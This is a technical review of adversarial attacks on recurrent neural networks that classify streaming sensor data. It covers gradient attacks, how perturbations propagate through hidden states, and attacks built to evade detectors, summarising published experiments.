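# Adversarial robustness of recurrent neural networks on streaming sensor data, and the cost of white-box attacks

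## Recurrent networks, sensor streams and adversarial perturbations

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and passes a summary of the elements so far, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks on sensor data, which also arrives one reading at a time, such as acceleration from a phone, voltage from a heart monitor, or signal strength from a radio. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output.

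The standard methods for finding such a change are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model and uses its gradients, the derivatives that measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each reading. Computing gradients takes time. An attacker working on a stored recording has plenty of time, but on a live stream the next reading arrives within milliseconds. The vulnerability of recurrent sensor models is therefore a separate question from how far the computation time protects them.

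### The recurrent update

At time step $t$ the network combines the new reading $x_t$ with the previous state $h_{t-1}$, and a readout turns the result into an output:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

The function $f$ has the same weights at every step. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) uses the plain version, which passes a weighted sum through a squashing function, $h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$. The past can influence the output at step $t$ only through $h_{t-1}$, because the network stores nothing else from earlier steps.

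Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences because the training signal from a late error shrinks as it travels back to early steps. According to *TinyDéjàVu* (2025), a paper on sensor models for microcontrollers, two gated variants became standard because of this problem, known as vanishing gradients. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, that multiplies another vector to set how much of it gets through. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the memory cell, and has gates that control how much of the old cell to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on as $h_t$. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell and uses only two gates.

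The principle is easiest to see in FastGRNN, a stripped-down gated cell that Kızılateş (2026), in *From Compression to Deployment*, runs on two very small microcontrollers. It has a single gate $z_t$ and a candidate state $\tilde h_t$:

$$z_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b_z), \qquad \tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b_h),$$

$$h_t = \big(\zeta(1 - z_t) + \nu\big) \odot \tilde h_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}.$$

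Here $\sigma$ maps its argument to between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $\zeta$ and $\nu$ are learned constants between 0 and 1. Where $z_t$ is near 1, the cell keeps almost all of the old state and adds a little of the candidate, and where $z_t$ is near 0, it replaces the old state with the candidate. Repeated additions can accumulate, and in the trained model the hidden state reaches magnitudes of about 62, far outside the range of a plain tanh network.

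### One accelerometer, two ways of running it

Kızılateş's system serves as a running example. Its data come from the three-axis accelerometer of a smartphone worn at the waist, sampled at 50 Hz. The network has a hidden state of 16 numbers and sorts the signal into six activities: walking, going upstairs, going downstairs, sitting, standing and lying. It works on windows of 128 samples, or 2.56 seconds, and the program resets the hidden state at every window boundary. One update takes an average of 9.21 milliseconds on one chip and 13 on the other, so both chips keep up with the sensor, which produces a sample every 20 milliseconds.

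Successive windows usually overlap. If a new 128-sample window started every 64 samples, each reading would appear in two windows. The overlap can be much greater. *Energy and Latency First* (Bothe, Saffar and Varshney, 2026) studies models that predict when a phone will switch between radio cells. These models make a new prediction every 40 milliseconds from the eight latest measurements, so each measurement appears in eight consecutive windows. If the network resets its state before each window, a tampered reading can affect only the windows that contain it.

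The alternative is stateful deployment, where the network runs on the continuous stream without resets. Each sample then requires one update, however long a history the output depends on, but there is no longer a fixed point after which a reading stops affecting the output. A network trained on short windows may also behave badly when left running. In one window that Kızılateş traced, one component of the state rose from −0.720 at sample 25 to 12.542 at sample 128. Without a reset, it could drift to values that never occurred in training.

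How often the network outputs a label also matters. With one output per window, the readout uses only the last state $h_T$, where $T$ is the number of time steps. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) define time-series classification this way in *TSFool*. With one output per step, the readout uses every $h_t$, and an attacker may want to change one label, several consecutive labels or all of them. Early labels are unstable even without an attack. In each of 100 test windows, Kızılateş looked for the sample from which the per-step label matched the final one for the rest of the window. The median was sample 74, about a second and a half in, and the latest was sample 125 of 128. In one window of a person standing still, the label went through "walking" and "upstairs" before it settled. An evaluation that counts every changed label as a success for the attacker would first have to account for this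 instability.

### Where recurrent sensor models are still in use

Recurrent networks no longer lead on accuracy in most comparisons. The alternatives are convolutional networks, which slide short filters along the signal; transformers, which compare all time steps with one another; and state-space models, which also carry a state forward but update it by a rule that is linear in that state. On the radio task, Bothe and colleagues measured F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.785 for an LSTM, 0.870 for a transformer, 0.914 for a convolutional network and 0.974 for a decision-tree method. For activity recognition by radar, *Fine-Grained Human Activity Recognition in Domestic Settings Using Ultra-Wideband Radar* reports closer results on five people held out of training, with the transformer at 97.16%, the convolutional network at 96.93%, a GRU at 96.45%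 and an LSTM at 92.91%.

The gap can look even wider on small devices. Saha's *Rethinking Temporal Models for TinyML* (2026) tested an LSTM and a convolutional network on the same microcontroller over five sensor datasets. The LSTM averaged 89.52% accuracy and took 2,038 milliseconds per window, while the convolutional network averaged 95.49% and took 27.6 milliseconds. But that LSTM had three stacked layers, and the timing is for processing a whole window at once. A recurrent network can instead spread the work over the window by processing samples as they arrive. This is how Kızılateş's much smaller cell, with 566 bytes of weights, meets a 20-millisecond deadline on far weaker hardware.

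Recurrent models persist on that kind of device. They also persist in hybrids, where a convolutional front end detects short patterns and a recurrent part combines them over the window. *Dynamic-Attentive Selective Mamba with Group-Aware Convolution*, which proposes a state-space model, calls these hybrids the dominant family in wearable activity recognition. Attack research also still commonly tests recurrent models. For example, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) include them alongside convolutional networks and transformers in *GENADA*.

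### Perturbations and budgets

Write $x$ for a whole window, which in the accelerometer example is 128 × 3 = 384 numbers, $y$ for its correct label and $F$ for the classifier. One way to define an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is as the smallest change that alters the answer:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x).$$

When the output is itself a sequence, Papernot and colleagues replace the condition by $\|F(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta$, where $y^*$ is the output sequence the attacker wants and $\Delta$ the error he will put up with. The other common definition fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and looks for the most harmful change within it:

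$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y).$$

$L$ is the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based their account of attack and defence on this second form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

The budget has a definite meaning only once we choose how to measure the size of a perturbation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three common measures. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 0.05 g (g being the acceleration of gravity) allows each of the 384 readings to change by up to 0.05 g. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation; if every reading changes by 0.05 g, it is 0.05 × √384, or about 0.98 g. The $L_0$ count is the number of readings changed, with no limit on the size of each change. These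 measures became common in work on images and may not suit acceleration traces.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear model to explain why such small changes can affect a network's output. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The largest single change stays at $\varepsilon$ while the effect grows with the number of inputs. They argue that LSTMs, among other architectures, were designed to behave fairly linearly because that makes training easier. This gives a reason to expect the weakness in recurrent networks, but its size in a particular network has to be measured.

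### Three gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies the linear argument directly:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains one derivative for each of the 384 readings. FGSM changes every reading by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, using one forward and one backward pass through the model. This is fast, but a single straight step can fail where the loss surface curves, and a smaller change would often have been enough.

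Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes $K$ smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y))\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any reading outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker may start at $x$ or at a random point within the budget, and may repeat the search from several such points. The basic iterative method (BIM) and iterative FGSM differ from PGD only in details. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM but takes roughly $K$ times the computation, and restarts multiply that further.

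Mądry and colleagues tested how much extra search improves the attack. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five example images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. In other runs, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. This is good evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attacker can do on those image classifiers. They did not test recurrent networks, so more work is needed to establish whether the finding applies to sensor streams.

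Carlini and Wagner drop the fixed budget and let the optimiser weigh the size of the change against its success. In the untargeted version that Wang and colleagues use, with $s_j$ for the model's score for class $j$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big\{ s_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x+\delta),\; 0 \Big\}.$$

The second term is positive while the correct class leads and zero once another class catches up, after which only the size of $\delta$ matters. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker may have to try several values. Carlini and Wagner's own experiments were targeted, meaning that the model had to output one particular wrong class. The method finds small perturbations but takes a long time. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*,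 say that it has a higher success rate than FGSM and BIM but must solve an optimisation problem for every perturbation.

All three attacks need the gradient with respect to the input. For a recurrent network, one can compute this gradient after unrolling the network into a chain of $T$ copies of its cell.

### What the attacker knows, and where the change gets in

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker has neither and can either query the model and learn from its outputs, or train a substitute and hope that perturbations that fool the substitute also fool the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, has separate headings for white-box and black-box evasion, where "evasion" means attacks on a model already in use.

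Researchers disagree about how realistic the white-box case is. Baronov and colleagues say it is often unrealistic. Carlini and Wagner defend it, arguing that an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model and attack that. For sensor models, this depends largely on the product. Some makers start from an open model, and Kızılateş has published his code and trained weights, so an attacker on that system would not need to steal the model. An attacker who knows the model may still not see all of its input. In Kurniawan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has accurate information about the model but has hacked only one of three body-worn sensors, at the chest, wrist or ankle, and must guess what the other two are measuring.

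The place where the change enters decides how much control the attacker has over it:

- **The physical signal.** Someone shakes or vibrates the device. The disturbance passes through the sensor's own sampling and filtering, so the attacker cannot set exact values.
- **The sensor.** Hacked firmware can report any number it likes, but only for its own channels.
- **The link.** Where readings travel over a network to a classifier elsewhere, someone on the route can alter them on the way, provided the altered readings still arrive in time.
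- **The stored record.** Someone edits a saved recording before the model reads it.

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, as written above, all require the complete window $x$. An attacker has the complete window when editing a stored record, such as an electrocardiogram that a hospital keeps overnight and analyses the next morning. In Kızılateş's live set-up, a short wire connects the accelerometer to the chip that runs the classifier, so an attacker would most likely tamper with the physical signal or the sensor. That attacker would have to commit to a change at sample 10 before sample 11 exists.

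## How a perturbation travels through the hidden state

Suppose an attacker alters the accelerometer reading at sample 10 and leaves all later readings alone. The network processes sample 10 only once. If the alteration affects the label at sample 60, its effect has to pass through the next 50 state updates, each of which can shrink, preserve or enlarge it.

### The error recursion

Run the same network twice from the same starting state, once on the clean readings $x_t$ and once on the altered readings $x_t + \delta_t$. Write $e_t$ for the state of the altered run minus the state of the clean run. Then

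$$e_t = f(h_{t-1} + e_{t-1},\; x_t + \delta_t) - f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

As long as the differences are small, the derivatives of $f$ on the clean run give a good approximation:

$$e_t \approx A_t e_{t-1} + B_t \delta_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}, \quad B_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}.$$

If the hidden state has 16 numbers and the sensor has three axes, $A_t$ is a 16 × 16 matrix and $B_t$ is 16 × 3. In the plain network, $A_t = D_t U$ and $B_t = D_t W$, where $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with each unit's tanh slope on the diagonal. The slope is 1 when the unit's input to tanh is 0 and falls towards 0 as the unit saturates.

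Both runs start from the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. Substituting the recursion into itself gives the error at the end of the window as a sum of contributions, one for each altered reading:

$$e_T \approx \sum_{k=1}^{T} A_T A_{T-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\, B_k\, \delta_k.$$

A change at step $k$ enters the hidden state once, through $B_k$, and is then multiplied by every later state matrix $A_t$. For the change at sample 10 and the label at sample 60, this means a product of 50 matrices. The label changes only if the readout responds to the resulting error. An error in a direction the readout doesn't respond to has no visible effect at first, but a later $A_t$ may turn it into a direction the readout does respond to.

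### A network with one unit

The product is easiest to follow when the state is a single number. Suppose the recurrent weight is $w$ and the unit stays near the middle of its range, where tanh is almost a straight line. Then $A_t = w$ at every step, and a single disturbance of size 1 has size $w^n$ after $n$ steps. At 50 Hz, its size after one second is $w^{50}$.

After one second, or 50 steps, the disturbance has shrunk to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5% of its original size, if $w = 0.9$. It keeps its original size if $w = 1$ and grows about 11-fold if $w = 1.05$.

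An attacker can also add the same small bias to every reading. The contributions then add up as $1 + w + w^2 + \dots$, which for $w = 0.9$ approaches $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. So although this unit loses almost all of a single disturbance within a second, the effect of a constant bias builds up to about ten times its one-step effect and stays there while the bias lasts. With $w = 1$ the sum grows without limit. It reaches 50 after one second and would reach 180,000 after an hour if the unit stayed linear.

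The effect of a perturbation on the hidden state does not stay linear, because tanh flattens out. With $w = 1.05$, no input, and a clean run that stays at 0, a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 0.011 in the first 50 steps. The slope of tanh falls as the state moves away from 0, so the growth eventually stops and the state settles at about 0.37. The two runs then stay that far apart. A disturbance of −0.001 would make the state settle at about −0.37 instead.

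### Why trained networks stay close to one

Making all the recurrent weights small would damp the signal along with the disturbance, because the same matrices carry both. A network that combines readings over a second or more needs some part of its state to persist through 50 updates. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the same derivatives govern how a disturbance spreads forward through the state and how gradients flow backward in training.

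*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) gives conditions for the derivatives across many steps to vanish (shrink exponentially towards zero) or explode (grow exponentially). Let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for tanh, and $\lambda_1$ the absolute value of the largest eigenvalue of $U$. The derivatives vanish if $\lambda_1 < 1/\gamma$. They can explode only if $\lambda_1 > 1/\gamma$, and even then they may not, because saturated units can cancel the effect of large weights. *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) describes the same problem using norms. If every factor has a norm of about $\lambda$, the product over $n$ steps has a norm of at most $\lambda^n$, so $\lambda$ must stay near 1 to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding.

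Eigenvalues can mislead over short periods. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of 1 in the second component causes a disturbance of about 19 in the first after ten steps (0.2 seconds at 50 Hz) before it decays. To rule out such growth, one has to check the largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Some defences keep this factor below 1 at every step, but doing so shortens the network's memory.

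The gate in a gated cell can also keep the factor that multiplies a disturbance at each step close to 1. In FastGRNN, the cell in Kızılateş's system, the new state contains the old one multiplied by the gate $z_t$, which gives a disturbance a direct path from one state to the next, also multiplied by $z_t$. Over a window of 128 samples, this path preserves 28% of the disturbance if the gate stays at 0.99, but only about a millionth if it stays at 0.9. The disturbance also changes the gate itself. An error of 0.001 in the gate shifts a state component of 60 by about 0.06, and states in the trained model do reach that size. An LSTM has a similar direct path through its memory cell.

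### The bound and the divergence condition of Deka and colleagues

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the network as a control system in which the perturbation is the control input. Their attack computes each perturbation from the current reading and state. To analyse it, they replace the step-by-step update with a differential equation, $\dot h = f(h, x)$, where $f$ now stands for the rate at which the state changes. The error then obeys $\dot e = A e + B \delta$, which is exact because $A$ and $B$ are averages of the derivatives of $f$ along the line between the clean and the altered state.

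For a disturbance of size $\alpha$, their upper bound on the error has the form

$$\|e(t)\| \;\le\; c \int_0^t \alpha\, \Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big\|\, ds \;\cdot\; \exp\!\left( \int_0^t \Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big\|\, ds \right).$$

The input derivatives enter the bound linearly and the state derivatives enter it exponentially, so Deka and colleagues conclude that the weights on the state affect the separation of the two runs more than the weights on the input. They derive the constant $c$ using an inequality that fails for errors in some directions, but applying the standard Bellman-Grönwall inequality directly to $e$ gives a bound of the same form with $c = 1$.

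The bound can be very loose. A norm is never negative, so the exponential factor can only grow, even in a network that shrinks every error. For the unit with $w = 0.9$, the differential equation is $\dot h = -0.1h$, with one step as the unit of time. The norm of the derivative is 0.1, so after 50 steps the exponential factor is $e^5$, or about 148, but a single disturbance has actually shrunk to $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, of its original size. The bound is useful as an upper limit but is little help in predicting what a particular network will do.

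To find out when errors must grow, Deka and colleagues use the matrix measure, which can be negative:

$$\mu(M) = \lim_{\theta \to 0^+} \frac{\|I + \theta M\| - 1}{\theta}.$$

Once the attacker stops, the error satisfies

$$\|e(t)\| \ge \|e(t_0)\| \exp \int_{t_0}^t -\mu(-A(s))\, ds.$$

If $\mu(-A)$ is negative, the right-hand side grows, so the two runs keep moving apart with no further interference. For a single linear unit, this is the case $w > 1$. For the plain tanh network, with $a_i$ for the total input to unit $i$, it is enough that every unit satisfies

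$$\frac{1}{1 - \tanh^2(a_i)} + \sum_{j \ne i} |U_{ij}| \;<\; U_{ii}.$$

Each unit must reinforce itself strongly enough to outweigh all its connections from other units and its saturation. The saturation term is 1 when $a_i = 0$, about 2.4 when $a_i = 1$ and about 14 when $a_i = 2$, so the condition quickly becomes hard to meet.

Deka and colleagues require this inequality to hold at every possible state between −1 and 1. No tanh network can satisfy that, because some states drive $a_i$ to at least $U_{ii}$ in size, where the saturation term is at least $\cosh^2(U_{ii})$, and $\cosh^2(u)$ is greater than $u$ for every $u$. Two states inside a bounded box also cannot move apart forever. The condition is still informative locally. While the units are near the middle of their range and reinforce themselves strongly, an error can grow after the perturbation that caused it ends. How often trained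 sensor networks are in that situation has to be measured, and the paper's experiments measure how often attacks succeed, not whether the networks meet the condition.

State-space models update their state linearly, so they lack the saturation that stops a perturbation from growing in a tanh network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) study Spacetime, a forecaster that encodes past values and then generates future ones. Without its nonlinear layers, the model is a single matrix $H$ that maps inputs to forecasts, and the largest error that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause is exactly the largest singular value of $H$. If the encoder's state matrix has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1, their bound on this error grows exponentially with the length of the input.

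In a test on a noisy sine wave, the error rose with input length. But the encoder's largest eigenvalue was between 0.87 and 0.93 in those runs, so an unstable encoder cannot explain the rise.

### After the attack has ended

A feed-forward image classifier carries nothing from one input to the next, so if an attacker alters only one video frame, the label for the next frame doesn't change. Derivatives also multiply from layer to layer in such a network, but the number of layers is fixed and each layer has its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) notes that a gain other than 1 in a shared matrix compounds exponentially.

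With a convolutional network, or a recurrent one that resets its state before each window, a tampered reading has no effect after it leaves the window. If a recurrent network carries its state forward instead, how long the effect lasts depends on the product of the $A$ matrices.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict their surroundings, points out the need to find out both whether an attack has corrupted the present state and whether later updates retain the corruption. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with simulated robots that bears on both questions. They attacked agents that control a robot from camera images and summarize past frames in a recurrent state, and varied which frames they attacked.

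The scores below are for the Dreamer agent on four tasks, averaged over a range of attack budgets. The highest possible score is 1. The gradient attack makes the state inferred from the current image inconsistent with the state predicted from the past.

| Frames attacked | Gradient attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.585 | 0.911 |
| First half only | 0.748 | 0.917 |
| Second half only | 0.802 | 0.942 |
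| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.921 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.963 | 0.966 |

Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second half, even though the same number of frames were attacked. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the recurrent state after the attack stops. That is plausible, but these agents also act on their surroundings. A robot that falls over early has to get up again even if its hidden state recovers at once, and it has more time left to lose points. *Towards Safe World Models* also notes, for attacks of this type, that we can't tell from the drop in performance how much of it came through the corrupted state. The effects of the corrupted state and of the agent's actions would be easier to separate on a wearable sensor, because the classifier's label does not affect how the wearer moves.

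The results for intermittent attacks suggest that clean input can correct errors in the hidden state. When the attack went from every second frame to every fourth, the gap between the gradient attack and random noise fell from 0.118 to 0.016, far more than the halving expected if each attacked frame caused damage independently. Three clean frames in a row seem to have removed most of the error, which in terms of the recursion means that the agent's state matrices shrank it.

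Sometimes the damage appears only when the attack stops. Anand and Pappas describe how this can happen in a linear encoder with an unstable zero. A steadily growing input can enlarge the encoder's internal state while barely changing its output, so an alarm that monitors the output does not trigger. When the attack stops, nothing cancels the enlarged state's effect on the output, and the forecasts go wrong. Anand and Pappas found an unstable zero in one small encoder they had trained. But the attack needs an input that keeps growing, so any fixed limit on the size of the perturbation would end it.

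### Altering one record to change the label of the next

An attacker can also exploit this persistence directly by altering current readings to change the label of a later reading that he leaves untouched. In *TEAM*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried this on network intrusion detection, where a recurrent classifier labels records of network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. They gave the classifier a sequence of eight malicious records and altered only the first six, aiming to have all eight labelled as normal.

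Liu and colleagues trained a small network to rewrite the features of a record that do not affect what the traffic does. They guided it with a substitute classifier trained on half of the target's training data. Because the substitute did not retain information from past records in quite the same way as the target, they multiplied its recurrent weights by a constant, which they call time dilation. The training objective had one term for the altered records and another for the unaltered records that followed. They call the attack white-box when the substitute has the same architecture as the target, although it does not have the target's weights.

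The clearest results came from floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. Without the attack, the classifiers mistook fewer than 0.1% of these records for normal traffic. After six altered records, the shares for substitutes of the same architecture were as follows:

| Target | First untouched record | Second untouched record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 35.25% | 7.07% |
| LSTM | 83.97% | 61.99% |
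| GRU | 95.57% | 80.2% |

The effect faded quickly in the plain network and slowly in the gated ones, as expected if gates preserve the state for longer. For port scans, however, the share of records the LSTM passed as normal rose from 88.99% on the first untouched record to 97.03% on the second. In several other categories the attack did not help or even backfired. The plain network passed 74.41% of infiltration and botnet records as normal without the attack and 58.13% after it.

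Two features of the design restrict what we can conclude about sensor streams. Liu and colleagues did not tightly limit how far the rewritten features could move, so these are not small perturbations in the usual sense. They also made the altered records look like normal traffic, and a classifier that uses context might lean towards "normal" after any six normal-looking records. They did not test whether other normal-looking records would have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that altering some inputs to a trained recurrent classifier can change the labels it gives to untouched ones, but not how small the alterations could be.

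### Early readings that gradients miss

Gradient attacks depend on the same product of matrices, in reverse order. If the network gives one label at the end of the window, the gradient of the loss with respect to reading $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = B_k^\top A_{k+1}^\top \cdots A_T^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}.$$

In the one-unit network with $w = 0.9$, the gradient for the first of 128 readings is about 1.5 millionths of the gradient for the last. The small gradient is accurate here, because changing the first reading has almost no effect on the label. FGSM would still change that reading by the full budget.

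The gradient can also vanish when an early reading does influence later states. For example, a single tanh unit with $w = 3$ and no input has two stable resting states, near 0.995 and −0.995. In either state, the unit is so saturated that its state derivative is about 0.03, so small disturbances disappear within a few steps. The product of these derivatives over 50 steps is about $10^{-76}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM and PGD, started from the clean reading, would then leave the early reading unchanged.

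But if one early reading lowers the unit's total input by 3, the state turns slightly negative, and within a few steps the unit settles near −0.995 and stays there. The gradient is correct for very small changes but does not predict the effect of this larger one. This is one way gradient masking arises, where a model looks robust because its gradients are uninformative. An attacker could find the switch without gradients by trying a few large changes to the early readings.

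## What counts as a small change in a sensor signal

To flip the saturated tanh unit, the attacker had to shift its total input by 3 in a single time step. Whether a change that large is allowed depends on the attacker's budget, which is usually meant to keep changes from being noticed. In work on images, the observer is a person looking at the picture, but for a sensor stream it is often unclear who or what would notice a change.

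### Budgets borrowed from images

Pixel values in a standard image file run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 on the change to each value means the same thing for every photograph. Sensor readings have no common range. An accelerometer measures acceleration in multiples of g, a heart monitor measures voltage in millivolts, and the sensors in a water plant measure both tank levels and flow rates.

Wang and colleagues compared attacks, running FGSM and PGD with the same default budget, ε = 0.3, on every dataset. They measured the size of the changes by adding them up over all time steps and dividing by the sum of the data's ranges at those steps. FGSM's changes came to about 25% of the range on two-channel heart recordings and 72% on a set of bone outlines converted to series. Neither change is small, and the same ε produced a relative change almost three times as large on the bone outlines as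 on the heart recordings.

Some changes that are hard to see in a picture are also obvious in a plot. Wang and colleagues altered one value in a photograph and one in an electrocardiogram (ECG), each by 37.72%. The altered pixel is hard to find, while the altered heartbeat has an obvious spike. They call this a toy case, and part of the difference arises because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and the ECG trace has about a hundred readings. But a line plot also shows each reading at its own point in time and joins it to its neighbours, so a single outlier stands out. The $L_\infty$ norm is the same for both changes, so it does not predict which one people will see.

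Often no person looks at the signal. In Kızılateş's system, for example, the user sees at most a label. A spike that would be obvious on a plot then doesn't reveal the attack, unless a program checks the readings or they contradict other information in the system. A program may also detect regularities that no person would see.

### The Camouflage Coefficient

Wang and colleagues argue that the smallest perturbation is not always the best hidden one, and that an altered series should still resemble its true class. Suppose a window $x^*$ belongs to class $i$ and the model now labels it $j$. Their Camouflage Coefficient is

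$$C(x^*) = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average of all test windows in class $i$, and $d_i$ is the average distance of those windows from $m_i$. Dividing by $d_i$ and $d_j$ accounts for some classes varying more than others. A value below 1 means the window is still relatively closer to its true class. If the value is above 1, they consider the attack a partial failure, because the window now resembles the class the model chose.

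Take windows of only two readings, in g. Let the average standing window be (1.00, 1.00), with a typical distance of 0.10, and the average walking window (1.36, 0.52), with a typical distance of 0.25. An attacker turns a standing window into (1.06, 0.92), and the model labels it "walking". Its distance is 0.10 from the standing average and 0.50 from the walking average, so

$$C = \frac{0.10/0.10}{0.50/0.25} = 0.5.$$

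If standing windows varied less, with a typical distance of 0.04, the same altered window would score 1.25. It would still be five times closer to the standing average, but it would be unusual for a standing window.

The next table gives averages over ten datasets. Wang and colleagues' attack, TSFool, moves a correctly classified window towards a similar one that the model already misclassifies.

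| Attack | Success rate | Change as share of range | Camouflage Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 37.13% | 1.0804 |
| PGD | 76.84% | 22.71% | 0.9938 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 69.90% | 5.16% | 0.9372 |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.8147 |

On average, FGSM fails this standard, even though it changes the label in most cases. TSFool also fails it on one of the ten datasets, where its success rate was 85.56% and its coefficient was 1.1306.

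The coefficient agreed only roughly with human judgement when Wang and colleagues checked it with 65 volunteers. The volunteers saw seven heartbeats altered by TSFool, whose coefficient on that dataset averaged 0.63, and said which class each trace fitted better. They chose the true class in 258 of 455 answers and the model's wrong class in 164. For two of the seven traces, most volunteers chose the wrong class. In a second test, they compared TSFool's traces with ones that PGD had made from the same heartbeats. They preferred TSFool's in 396 of 455 answers, but this comparison was easy for TSFool because PGD visibly distorted the traces.

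One weakness of the formula is that it does not include the original window. An attacker could replace a standing window with a quite different standing window and still get a good score, even if the signal jumped where the replacement began. Isolated spikes also have little effect on the score. Suppose a typical standing window differs from the class average by 0.1 g in each of its 384 numbers, a distance of about 1.96 g. A spike of 1 g in a single number raises this distance by only about 15%, although it would stand out clearly on a plot.

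The class average can be misleading. Walking windows start at different points in the stride, so their peaks and troughs cancel when we average them. The result is nearly flat and looks more like standing than like any real walking window. The coefficient makes more sense for recordings that all start at the same point in a cycle.

### Adding a detector to the attack

If a program checks the signal, an attacker can try to fool both it and the classifier. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) train a detector $D$ to estimate the probability that a window has been attacked. They start with strong attacks, which are easy to recognise. Whenever the detector's accuracy exceeds 90%, they weaken the attack by a fifth and train the detector further, so that it learns to recognise smaller changes.

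They then freeze the detector and add it to the objective of an iterative gradient attack:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \big[L(x^{(k)}, y) - \lambda \log D(x^{(k)})\big]\Big).$$

The first term rewards a wrong label. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, grows as the detector becomes more confident that the window is clean. Each step now needs gradients from two networks.

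Sokerin and colleagues measure harm to the classifier as 1 minus its F1 score on attacked windows, and concealment as 1 minus the detector's F1 score. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. They tested four models, one of them a recurrent network with attention, on six datasets, and compared their attack with SGM, an earlier method that penalises jagged perturbations. The table gives averages over the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

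| Attack | Harm | Concealment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Iterative FGSM with detector term | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

Adding the detector term made the attack somewhat less harmful but much better concealed. Combining the two losses by their harmonic mean preserved more of the harm, at 0.819, with concealment of 0.800.

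Concealed attacks did worst against the recurrent model. Its published combined scores average 0.63 over the six datasets, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for the other three models. On one dataset of household power use, the detector term raised the recurrent model's score only from 0.376 to 0.379. These results do not establish that recurrent classifiers resist concealed attacks better, because Sokerin and colleagues paired each classifier with a detector of the same type, and the recurrent detector may have been harder to evade.

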